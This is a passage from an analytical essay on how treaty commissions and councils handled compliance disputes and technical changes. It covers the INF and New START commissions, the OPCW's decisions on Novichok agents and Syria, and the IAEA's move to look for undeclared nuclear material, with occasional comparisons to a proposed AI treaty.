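Under a short provision of the INF Treaty, Article XIII, either party could call a meeting to resolve compliance questions or to agree on measures "to improve the viability and effectiveness of this Treaty" (quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute*, 2016). START I's commission could do the same. According to a footnote in the State Department's *Annex 1 to the JCIC Protocol*, American officials called the changes it agreed on "viability and effectiveness" changes and wrote them directly into the published text.

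New START limited this power in its main text. As the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* sets out in the first paragraph of Article XV, an amendment enters into force the way the treaty itself did, through ratification by both countries. The second paragraph covers changes to the Protocol, the long technical document attached to the treaty. If a change does "not affect substantive rights or obligations", the parties use the commission to agree on it, "without resorting to the procedure for making amendments". Raising the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would clearly need an amendment, but two commissioners could move the deadline for a meeting.

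The treaty does not specify who decides whether a change is substantive. In practice the two governments decide together, because the commission can act only when both agree. A delegation that considers a proposal substantive can refuse to sign, and the other side then has to seek an amendment. If both consider the proposal technical, no court can overrule them.

The only other check was domestic. While the Senate was considering New START, the State Department assured senators in a fact sheet, the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), that the commission could "in no way" change substantive rights and obligations. The parties could negotiate an amendment there, but it would still need the Senate's consent. The commission's discussions were confidential, but its written agreements were public unless it decided otherwise,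 which made it more open than the ABM Treaty's commission. Still, the executive branch would decide first whether a change was technical, and senators could object only afterwards.

Missile defence was the most sensitive case. The commission's tasks included discussing the features that distinguish missile-defence interceptors and their launchers from offensive ones. *“New START” and Missile Defense* (Ford 2010) discussed the commission as part of the political fight over whether the treaty would restrict American missile defences. On the State Department's account, the commission could not have imposed such a restriction, because a new limit on interceptors would be a substantive obligation.

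The same line restricted what the commission could do about new weapons. Under Article V, a party that believed a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging could raise the question in the commission. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) reports that General John Hyten wanted the two countries to expand the treaty to cover weapons that Russia was developing. The commission could resolve whether the existing text applied to such a weapon, but if the text did not, the two commissioners could not bring the weapon under the limits just by signing an agreement.

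### Repairs to START I

The Soviet Union broke up a few months after signing START I, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The governments used a separate protocol, which needed ratification, to settle who the parties were. But the commission's rules were written for two members, and it now had five.

The START commission used its first agreement, dated 23 October 1992, to adapt its own rules to five governments. The agreement, which the State Department published in *START Treaty JCIC Agreements*, set out how the five would consent to later agreements and gave them 30 days to reply. It also added an annex to the protocol governing the commission. The annex replaced some of the old rules and gave all five governments the right to attend special sessions.

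The new procedure was still in use seventeen years later. On 21 October 2009, with START I due to expire in December, the American and Russian representatives signed Agreement 56, on how to end the permanent American monitoring at Votkinsk, a Russian missile plant. *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009), a U.S. diplomatic cable, shows that they signed it during the talks on New START, without the other three parties. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine then had to consent separately, under the annex that the 1992 agreement had added. This let the two governments with the most at stake work out the details without waiting for all five delegations to meet.

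A second group of documents dealt with maps. In the first of the State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements* (2002), dated 8 May 1996, the parties changed the boundary of the maintenance facility at Teykovo, a Russian base for missiles on road-mobile launchers. The following summer the commission met for five weeks and, according to reports collected by the Acronym Institute, produced 13 agreements, mostly about the size of the sites open to inspection.

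If inspectors may search only inside a site's boundary, a smaller site gives them less to search, so moving the boundary is more than a technical change. The governments still handled such changes in the commission, along with who paid for inspections and whether diplomats could meet inspectors at the airport. They seem to have treated the right to inspect a base as substantive and its exact perimeter as a detail. This works as long as both sides have bases to inspect and neither wants to prompt the other to shrink its sites in return.

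### Flight-test data under New START

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to the ground. A foreign government can learn a good deal from them. START I required extensive exchanges of telemetry because several of its limits were hard to verify without them. According to the Defense Department's summary of New START, none of that treaty's limits depended on telemetry. The parties still agreed to exchange some as a confidence-building measure, and left the amount to the treaty's commission.

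The State Department explained the procedure to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Early each year, delegates met in the commission to discuss the previous year's launches and agree on how many each side would share data from. The number was the same for both sides and never more than five. Each side chose which of its own launches to share. If one side had flown four missiles and the other seven, and they agreed on three, each would hand over data from three flights, and the side with seven could withhold data from its four most revealing tests.

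On 19 February 2013, the heads of the two delegations, John Ordway and Vladimir Leontyev, signed that year's decision in Geneva, as a photograph in *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) records. The Protocol allowed the first 65 days of the year for the discussion, and they signed on day 50.

Even this modest exchange needed supporting rules. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) and the seven agreements that followed it show what the delegates worked on:

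| No. | Date | What it did | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2012 | Set out how each side demonstrates its recordings and playback equipment | The treaty in general |
| 2 | February 2012 | Defined which part of a flight the data must cover | The treaty in general |
| 3 | September 2012 | Let each side acquire the other's playback equipment | Power to agree additional measures |
| 4 | September 2012 | Let inspectors check whether anyone had tampered with containers holding their radiation detectors | Power to agree additional measures |
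| 5 | February 2014 | Added a measurement to inspections of Trident II missiles | Power to agree additional measures |
| 6 | October 2015 | Extended the deadline for the yearly telemetry discussion | Article XV, paragraph 2 |
| 7 | April 2017 | Revised the list of American radiation detectors and the controls on them | Article XV, paragraph 2 |
| 8 | October 2017 | Changed the periods that two data reports in 2018 had to cover | Article XV, paragraph 2 |

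Some of this is very detailed, and the list of American equipment in Agreement 3 includes a keyboard, a mouse and two interface cables. Agreement 2 is more important. It requires data from the ignition of the first stage until, in a normal flight, the command to separate the device that releases the warheads. The exchange does not cover how that device then moves and releases its warheads.

Agreement 6 is the clearest example of changing a treaty's text without formally amending the treaty. It replaced one sentence of the Protocol to give the parties 120 days, instead of 65, to hold the telemetry discussion, and it took effect on signature. The parties soon used the extra time. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, records that the thirteenth session ran from 29 March to 11 April 2017, which would have been too late under the old rule.

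On the last day of that session, the commissioners signed Agreement 7, which tested the limits of Article XV a little more. It let each side put its own seals on the cases holding the inspectors' radiation detectors. If a detector was found to be capable of measuring anything other than neutrons, the inspectors had to take it out of the country. This gave inspectors duties that the ratified text had not imposed. Both governments nonetheless treated the change as technical, so nobody had reason to consult an outside lawyer, who might have disagreed. They presumably considered it technical because it did not affect the weapons limits or the right to count warheads.

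### The 9M729 missile

The INF commission faced a much harder problem with weaker tools. The treaty's on-site inspections ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The commission met only when a party asked, and it did not meet between 2003 and 2016.

In 2013, the Obama administration began raising concerns with Moscow that Russia had tested a banned ground-launched cruise missile, and in July 2014 it made the charge public. Russia denied it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes several years of meetings in which neither side changed its position. Russian officials complained that the Americans had not given enough detail to identify the missile, while American officials, who were reluctant to reveal how they knew about it, replied that they had given more than enough.

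Russia made its own complaints, arguing that launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, and that some American armed drones and target missiles also broke the treaty. The United States rejected all three claims.

In October 2016, the United States finally called a session of the Special Verification Commission. The commission met in Geneva in mid-November (Tabirian 2016, *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*) for its thirtieth session and its first in thirteen years. Both sides presented their concerns but made no progress.

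In late 2017 the Trump administration publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that a missile with that name existed but said its range was within the treaty's limits. The commission met again in Geneva that December, with no more success.

A year later Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the charge. The treaty allowed a country to test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal on its own, but if the missile was the same, Russia had a mobile ground-launched weapon with a banned range.

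In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the INF Treaty by destroying the missiles, their launchers and the associated equipment. In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry instead displayed the missile's canister near Moscow and said the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, arguing that a static display could not show the missile's range. On 2 February the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its participation. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

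By 2016 the commission could probably have done little. Russia already had the missile, and it could not destroy a deployed weapon without more or less admitting the violation, much as the Soviet Union could not quietly correct the Krasnoyarsk radar. An earlier session might have had a better chance, when Russia could still have cancelled a test programme without explaining why. But the United States waited three years after first raising the matter before it used the commission, which the treaty had created for such disputes. A right to inspect test ranges or missile stores would also have helped by giving the delegates some shared facts. They had only Russian denials and American intelligence that Washington would not fully disclose.

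### Converted submarines and bombers

New START had working inspections and a commission that met regularly, but the commission still could not settle a dispute, this time raised by Russia.

The treaty limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether or not they were deployed. A government could reduce its total by destroying equipment or converting it so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The United States converted 56 launch tubes for Trident II missiles, four on each of its 14 missile submarines. It reportedly removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted the covers shut. Data examined in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* confirm that it also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

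Both countries had to meet the limits by 5 February 2018. The Arms Control Association reported 779 launchers and bombers for Russia and exactly 800 for the United States. That month, the Russian Foreign Ministry publicly objected that it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were unable to use nuclear weapons. Counting them would raise the American total to 897. Russia also objected that the United States had classed four missile silos as training silos and left them out of its data. Including those silos as well would bring the total to 901.

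The two sides disagreed about what "incapable" meant. The Russians thought the tubes should still count, because a crew could presumably put the gas generators back and unbolt the covers. The Americans replied that the treaty did not require a conversion to be permanent. The Protocol listed removing launch equipment among several acceptable ways to convert a submarine launcher, and Russian inspectors could check that the tubes were still out of action. The State Department, in a statement quoted in the Butler Eagle, an American newspaper, said that its procedures were "in full compliance with its treaty obligations" and offered to keep discussing technical questions.

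The American reading of the text seems stronger, but the Russians had a point too, because the Protocol also required that the other side be able to confirm the results of a conversion. If the procedure was ambiguous, the converting side had to demonstrate it, but the Protocol had no rule for what would happen if the other side remained unconvinced. When the Senate approved the treaty, it foresaw the same problem with Russian conversions and ordered the President to report every year on any procedure that remained ambiguous after a demonstration.

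The two governments reportedly considered a joint statement in 2017 that would have recorded their disagreement, but they never issued one. In April 2018, a senior Russian Foreign Ministry official made full American compliance a condition for discussing an extension of the treaty. In October, the ministry repeated its complaint about the reductions the United States claimed to have made. TASS (2018), the Russian state news agency, quoted it as saying, "We cannot verify that." Moscow agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years even though the question was still open.

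The commission had solved a similar-looking problem in 2014. Inspectors counting the warheads on a Trident II could see only a covered front section, and the Russians wanted to be sure that the Americans had fitted the cover as demonstrated. Under Agreement 5, American crews would measure the distance from the cover to the third-stage motor twice, and the average had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark. This took a measuring device and a few extra minutes, whereas accepting the Russian view of the 56 tubes would have put the United States over a central limit or forced it to make expensive changes to its submarines.

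The military stakes were fairly small, because the United States could already add warheads to missiles that were not fully loaded. But the American argument depended on inspectors being able to check the tubes, and inspections stopped in 2020.

### The end of New START

Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during negotiations on restarting them, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States. The commission was due to meet in Cairo on 29 November to deal with this. Two weeks before the meeting, in the arms control podcast *New New START or New Finish?*, Lewis and Stein (2022) asked how the two countries could inspect each other's nuclear sites during the war in Ukraine. Russia postponed the session the day before it was due to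 open. Russian officials blamed the situation around Ukraine and said the Americans wanted to discuss only inspections.

On 28 February 2023 Russia notified the United States that it was suspending New START. President Vladimir Putin said that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were supporting Ukraine. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes what followed. Russia stopped sending notifications the same day. In March, the United States proposed an emergency session of the commission, but Russia promptly refused. The United States declared the suspension legally invalid two weeks after it began.

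The treaty text supports the American position, at least on its face. Article XIV allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests, but the treaty had no clause on suspension. Russia chose not to withdraw, perhaps because it wanted the United States to keep to the limits. No court had jurisdiction over the question, and Russia refused to attend the treaty's commission, the only body that could have discussed it.

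The United States then withheld information too, calling this a lawful countermeasure (a breach that international law permits in response to another state's breach). It stopped providing its twice-yearly data in March 2023 and its routine notifications in June. The yearly telemetry exchange also stopped. The State Department pointed out that the parties had to agree in the commission on the number of launches to be covered, so the exchange could not take place without a meeting.

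Russia said throughout that it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. By the end of 2024, American officials could no longer tell whether it had done so. They were highly confident that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. They could not check this by satellite, because satellites can't detect how many warheads are inside a missile. The officials did not conclude, however, that Russia's violations threatened American national security.

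New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The US government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The commission's agreements on telemetry and inspections ended with it, because the parties had made them only for the life of the treaty.

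The American government did not regret the end of New START. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), President Donald Trump called it a "bad deal", and Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, objected that it covered neither China's growing arsenal nor Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China has refused to join talks on a wider agreement, and Russia wants any such agreement to include Britain and France.

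American and Russian negotiators discussed the expiry in Abu Dhabi that week. Axios reported a possible informal deal to keep to the limits for six months, which *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) called a "handshake deal". The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere" (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The two countries did agree to reopen a high-level military channel that had been closed since 2021.

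Little happened after that. In March DiNanno told senators that the expiry had opened the way to an "improved and modernized agreement", the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US Sees Opportunity for Improved Treaty in New START Expiration* (2026). In July Russia's envoy in Geneva was still blaming Washington for the treaty's end. On 28 September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time once they did. DeCamp noted in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) that the two countries had no nuclear arms control treaty left in force.

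## Chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards: councils with inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna each employ their own inspectors and have a governing council that can vote. No single government can stop either from working by refusing to meet, as Russia could with New START's commission.

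The OPCW applies the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them.

### Who decides at the OPCW

All parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year. Between sessions, a 41-member Executive Council supervises the work, and a Technical Secretariat carries out the inspections. *Article VIII* allots ten Council seats to Western European and other states, nine each to Africa and Asia, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, and five to Eastern Europe. The last seat rotates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. The regional groups are supposed to give 16 of the seats to the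 countries with their largest chemical industries, which have the most facilities to inspect. Members serve two-year terms.

The Council and the Conference count votes differently. On matters of substance, the Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference must first try for consensus. If that fails, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours for more negotiation, and then two-thirds of the members "present and voting" can decide. Abstentions don't count there, so a proposal would pass by sixty votes to thirty even if everybody else abstained. Both bodies prefer to avoid voting, and the OPCW describes its Council as generally guided by consensus.

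When the Council suspects a violation, it can ask the government concerned to correct the problem by a deadline, inform the other parties, and recommend measures to the Conference. It takes grave and urgent cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Conference can suspend a member's rights but can't expel a member.

The Soviet-American commissions had no equivalent of the Secretariat. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, and they must tell the Council about any doubts over compliance that they could not resolve with the country concerned. The delegates arguing over the 9M729 missile had no such independent source of facts. But the inspectorate is small, with about 100 people, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026).

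### Asking another government to explain

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* gives a government that doubts another's compliance several ways to raise the question. One is to write directly to the other government, which has ten days to send enough information to answer the concern. Another is to go through the Council, which must forward the request within 24 hours. The other government again has ten days to reply, and the Council passes on the answer within another 24 hours.

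If the answer is inadequate, the requesting government can have the Council ask again, and the Council may call for a group of experts to examine the evidence. The government can then demand a special session of the Council. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request went to the Council, or if the matter is urgent, the government can seek a special session of the Conference, which requires the support of a third of the members. Either body can recommend a remedy at its special session.

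Governments have been slow to use these steps in the most serious cases. In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The British government told the Council that Russia was probably responsible, and Russia replied that Britain should send a formal request under Article IX. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that Britain chose not to. It asked the OPCW for technical help instead, and OPCW laboratories confirmed which chemical the attackers had used.

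Three years later Britain did use Article IX. On 5 October 2021 it and 44 other countries sent Russia four questions about the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent in August 2020. Russia answered two days later, well inside the deadline, with a long set of documents that, on Kelle's account, did not address the questions. It also accused several European governments of misusing the Convention. The 45 countries sent a second note on 5 November, according to a US compliance report published by Iran Watch. At the Conference that month, they and ten others repeated the request. A joint statement quoted in The Trench's *OPCW* called Russia's counter-accusations "an attempt to deflect attention".

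The group then stopped without formally asking the Council to obtain an answer. The deadline had produced a quick reply, but the procedure could not ensure that the reply was useful.

### The challenge inspection

The strongest tool in Article IX is the challenge inspection. Any party may request one at any facility or location on another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. The requesting party sends the request to the Council and to the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat. The Director-General checks that the request is in order and gives the inspected country at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team arrives.

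The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and the two governments involved may not vote. The negotiators chose this rule to make it hard for an accused government's allies to protect it. A government that controlled a third of the Council could block an ordinary decision but not an inspection.

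No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that governments don't make formal challenges when a great power backs the suspected violator. They therefore propose that an AI treaty trigger some inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Writing about the poisoning of Navalny, Kelle doubted that an inspection could have proved who did it and was certain that requesting one would have divided the parties further.

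The rules also give an accuser reasons to hesitate. The inspected government may shield sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under the Convention's Verification Annex, it can also keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive, which is long enough to move a few flasks of nerve agent. An inspection that finds nothing comes close to clearing the suspected government. The Council then has to consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one, and may discuss charging it for the inspection.

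Governments have had easier options too. Britain and Germany asked for technical visits to their own territory, and the OPCW set up a special fact-finding mission for Syria. These need the host's consent, which rules them out where they matter most. Russia itself first proposed a technical visit over the Navalny case, but the visit never took place. Challenge inspections may still deter some violations, since no government can be sure it will never face one, but after nearly thirty years without a request it is hard to know how much.

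### Adding Novichok agents to the control list

The Salisbury poisoning also exposed a gap in the Convention's lists. Under Article II, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. The poison was therefore illegal as a weapon whether or not it was listed. The lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little use except as weapons, but it did not include the Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists.

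Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but deliberately kept them out of the negotiations. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), they did so to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid drawing attention to a new class of poison.

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has two procedures for changing the text. An amendment needs a special conference where a majority of all parties vote in favour and none votes against, followed by ratification by every country that voted in favour. Technical and administrative changes to the annexes go through a faster route, as do all changes to the lists of chemicals. A draft treaty on AI copies this part of the Convention. The Convention's negotiators kept the detailed rules on challenge inspections out of the faster route, so the parties can't weaken them without a full amendment.

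On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) reproduces the decisions that followed, with most of the dates:

| Step | Time allowed | What happened | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
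| A party submits the text | None set | 16 October 2018 | 0 |
| The Director-General evaluates it | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| The Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | It recommended adoption on 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Any party may object | 90 days from the recommendation | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 | 175 |
| The Conference settles a contested proposal | Its next session | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
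| The change takes effect for all parties | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

Kelle gives the last date as 20 June, but Costanzi and Koblentz's date of 7 June fits the 180-day rule. If nobody had objected, the Council's recommendation would have become final after 90 days, and the process could have taken about a year. Russia's objection added roughly eight months.

In January Russia dissociated itself from the Council's consensus without opposing it. By then it had also submitted its own five-part proposal. Two parts covered narrow versions of the families in the Western text, and a third added one more Novichok agent. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated class of poisons that the US Army had studied in the Cold War. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some books had described as Novichok agents, but the Secretariat's experts thought the group did not meet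 the criteria for Schedule 1.

The Council voted down the Russian package on 25 February 2019, mainly because of the fifth part. Burundi objected to the rejection on the same day that Russia objected to the Western proposal, so both proposals went to the Conference. Russia suggested merging them. The Western sponsors refused, and in September Russia dropped the fifth part. The Conference then adopted both proposals together by consensus. They were the first changes to the schedules since 1997.

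An objection under Article XV therefore only moves the decision to a larger body, which can decide by a two-thirds vote. Russia could have lost a vote there, which probably helped persuade it to give up the fifth part. The sponsors might have won on their own text without conceding anything, but they accepted four Russian additions that did them no harm and got a rule that no government had opposed. Costanzi and Koblentz called this a victory for diplomacy, and the schedules, taken alone, support that judgment.

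Changing the list did less to prevent poisonings. By Kelle's count, the Western text covered about 300 billion possible molecules, excluding some of the more complicated variants. Yet the chemical used on Navalny in August 2020 was on neither list, although it combined features of two of the new entries. The change also did not require governments to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet chemists, the agents were first made.

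### Who carried out the attacks in Syria?

The Conference adopted the Novichok changes by consensus. Over Syria it had already begun to vote against determined opposition.

Investigators had established that someone was using chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war, but the OPCW's fact-finding mission had no mandate to identify who was responsible (International Peace Institute, 2017). A joint UN-OPCW body had that mandate, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. But the Security Council had created the joint body, and did not renew its mandate after Russia vetoed the renewal.

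Britain and its allies turned to the OPCW and requested a special session of the Conference, which needs the support of a third of the members. More than 64 countries backed the request, according to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018). The session opened on 26 June 2018. 152 parties attended, and they adopted the agenda in the first vote by 98 to nine (OPCW, *Report of the Fourth Special Session*, 2018). Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Kazakhstan and Venezuela each proposed an amendment to the British draft, but all five failed, none with more than 23 votes in favour. The draft passed by 82 votes to 24, with India and South Africa joining Russia, China and Syria in voting against.

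The OPCW's 2018 decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* required the Secretariat to set up arrangements to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It also let any party investigating an attack on its own territory ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the attackers.

In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the head of the Russian delegation argued that no part of the OPCW had the power to assign blame, and that the parties could grant that power only by amending the Convention under Article XV. He said attribution was an important part of coercing states, which only the Security Council could do. He also objected that the decision created obligations that governments had not accepted when they signed.

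The majority relied on Article VIII, which lets the Conference take decisions on "any questions, matters or issues" related to the Convention and requires it to review compliance. The decision also cited a passage in the Verification Annex that requires inspectors investigating an alleged use to report anything they find that might identify the weapon's origin. It would be odd if the parties' power to review compliance did not let them ask their inspectors to identify who had violated the Convention.

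Russia's argument is stronger on the narrower point. The passage in the Annex belongs to a formal procedure for investigating alleged use, with its own safeguards, and the Syrian mission worked outside it. Setting up a permanent investigating function is also a larger step than asking for one report. Still, the decision did not ban any new conduct, and the new obligation that Kalamanov complained of is hard to identify. An ordinary reading of Article VIII probably supports the majority.

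The choice of procedure settled the outcome. Russia or Syria could have blocked the proposal alone under the amendment rule, but under the rule the Conference used, blocking it required more than a third of the votes cast.

Opponents of the new powers kept fighting them through the organisation's ordinary business. In November 2018 members voted 82 to 30 against a Russian-backed draft aimed at those powers, The Moscow Times reported. Russia and Iran then forced a vote on the budget that would pay for the work, and members approved it by 99 to 27. Gulf Times described this as the first budget vote in the OPCW's history.

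### Syria loses its vote

The new investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. That July the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and production sites, among other measures. Syria did not do so.

On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights (SpaceWar). The OPCW had never done this to a member before (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Syria lost its votes in the Conference and Council, the right to stand for election to the Council, and the right to hold office (Security Council Report, *OPCW C-25/DEC.9*), but its duties under the Convention stayed in place.

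Losing its vote in The Hague was a mild penalty for a government accused of gassing its own people. In 2023 the Conference went further and recommended that members prevent exports to Syria of chemicals and equipment that could be used in a weapons programme. A Russian diplomat complained, in remarks carried by TASS, that only 65 members had been willing to associate themselves with the measure. These penalties did not make Bashar al-Assad's government give up its hidden stocks.

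Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities began to cooperate with the inspectors. In October 2025 the Council adopted Qatar's plan to speed up the destruction of whatever remained. The next month, the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which authorized the Council to restore Syria's rights, taking account of any progress, rather than restoring them itself. The decision also stated that it set no precedent.

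That was a sensible use of a governing council. The original suspension would have lasted until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure on a list written for a different government. The Council can now weigh partial progress and act without waiting for the next annual session.

### Nerve agents and the police

In December 2021 the Conference voted on how to interpret the Convention. One purpose the Convention permits is "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which lets police use tear gas. But it does not define law enforcement, and some governments had looked at chemicals that knock people out by acting on the central nervous system. Russian special forces pumped such a chemical into a Moscow theatre in October 2002 to end a siege. The Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* reports that 125 people died from its effects.

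The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that spraying these chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The Convention lets a government use a toxic chemical for a permitted purpose only in types and quantities that suit that purpose. The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that an aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the dose must be high enough to act fast, so the safety margin can be very small. They had also concluded that these chemicals do not meet the Convention's definition of riot control agents. The decision covers only aerosol use and, because it rests on current science, asks the advisers to keep that science under review.

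The Conference adopted it by 85 votes to ten, with 33 abstentions. Russia had objected since March, when the Council recommended the text. Its ambassador, Shulgin, noted in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (2021) that the sponsors had carefully called the document an "understanding" rather than a decision, and said it bypassed Article XV. After the December vote, a Russian diplomat told TASS that OPCW bodies could decide only by consensus, so the text would have no legal or practical meaning.

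The second claim is wrong, because Article VIII expressly allows a two-thirds vote. The first is more serious, although the sponsors had a good argument from the text and the understanding looks much more like interpretation than the attribution decision did. As the right-to-strike opinion confirmed, a good reading adopted over ten objections is still not an agreement of the parties under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention. The understanding is a valid decision of the Conference, and a court could give it weight, but it does not show that Russia has accepted that reading.

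The three votes look less overwhelming when set against the whole membership:

| Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of all 193 members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of attacks, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 46 present but not voting for or against | 42% |
| Syria's rights, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 45% |
| Aerosolised nervous-system agents, December 2021 | 85 | 10 | 33 | 44% |

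None of the three had the support of half the members. They passed easily because the Conference does not count absences or abstentions. They would have failed under the amendment rule even if nobody had voted against them.

Recorded votes have also become routine. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2023), a hawkish Washington think tank, counted 11 in the Conference and Council in the two years or so from April 2021. Nine concerned internal business such as budgets and draft reports, and the Western side won every vote. In November 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the Council. The OPCW can still act, but Russia, whose conduct worries the majority most, now takes little part in its decisions and rejects some of them outright.

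### How the IAEA came to look for undeclared material

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The outgoing Board chooses some of them for their advanced nuclear technology, and the annual conference of all members elects 22. The agency's Statute requires only a simple majority of those present and voting for most decisions.

The Board's most important interpretation concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Parties without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, under which the IAEA verifies that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each concludes its own agreement with the agency, based on a model the Board approved in 1971. The government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts, take measurements, and install seals and cameras. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the present workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year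 across more than 1,300 facilities.

For two decades the inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a site they had visited regularly. Iraq's declared material had been largely in order, so the inspectors had little warning from checking the accounts.

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections where necessary to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful use was under safeguards. A year later it tried to use this power in North Korea, where samples suggested the government had separated more plutonium than it admitted. After looking at American satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites, the Board called on North Korea to let inspectors in. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that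 it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

In March 1995, the Board made a general statement that safeguards should verify the "correctness and completeness" of a government's declarations. Correctness means that the declared material is where it should be, and completeness means that the government has declared all the material it should have. The Board did not amend any safeguards agreements to include this.

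Lawyers still argue about whether it had to. Laura Rockwood, who spent many years in the IAEA's legal office, has defended the Board's reading. The model agreement gives the agency a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" material in peaceful activities, and doesn't mention whether the government has declared it. The provision for special inspections would also make little sense if inspectors could visit only declared sites. And a safeguards system that ignored hidden material would have been of little use in the kind of case it was meant for.

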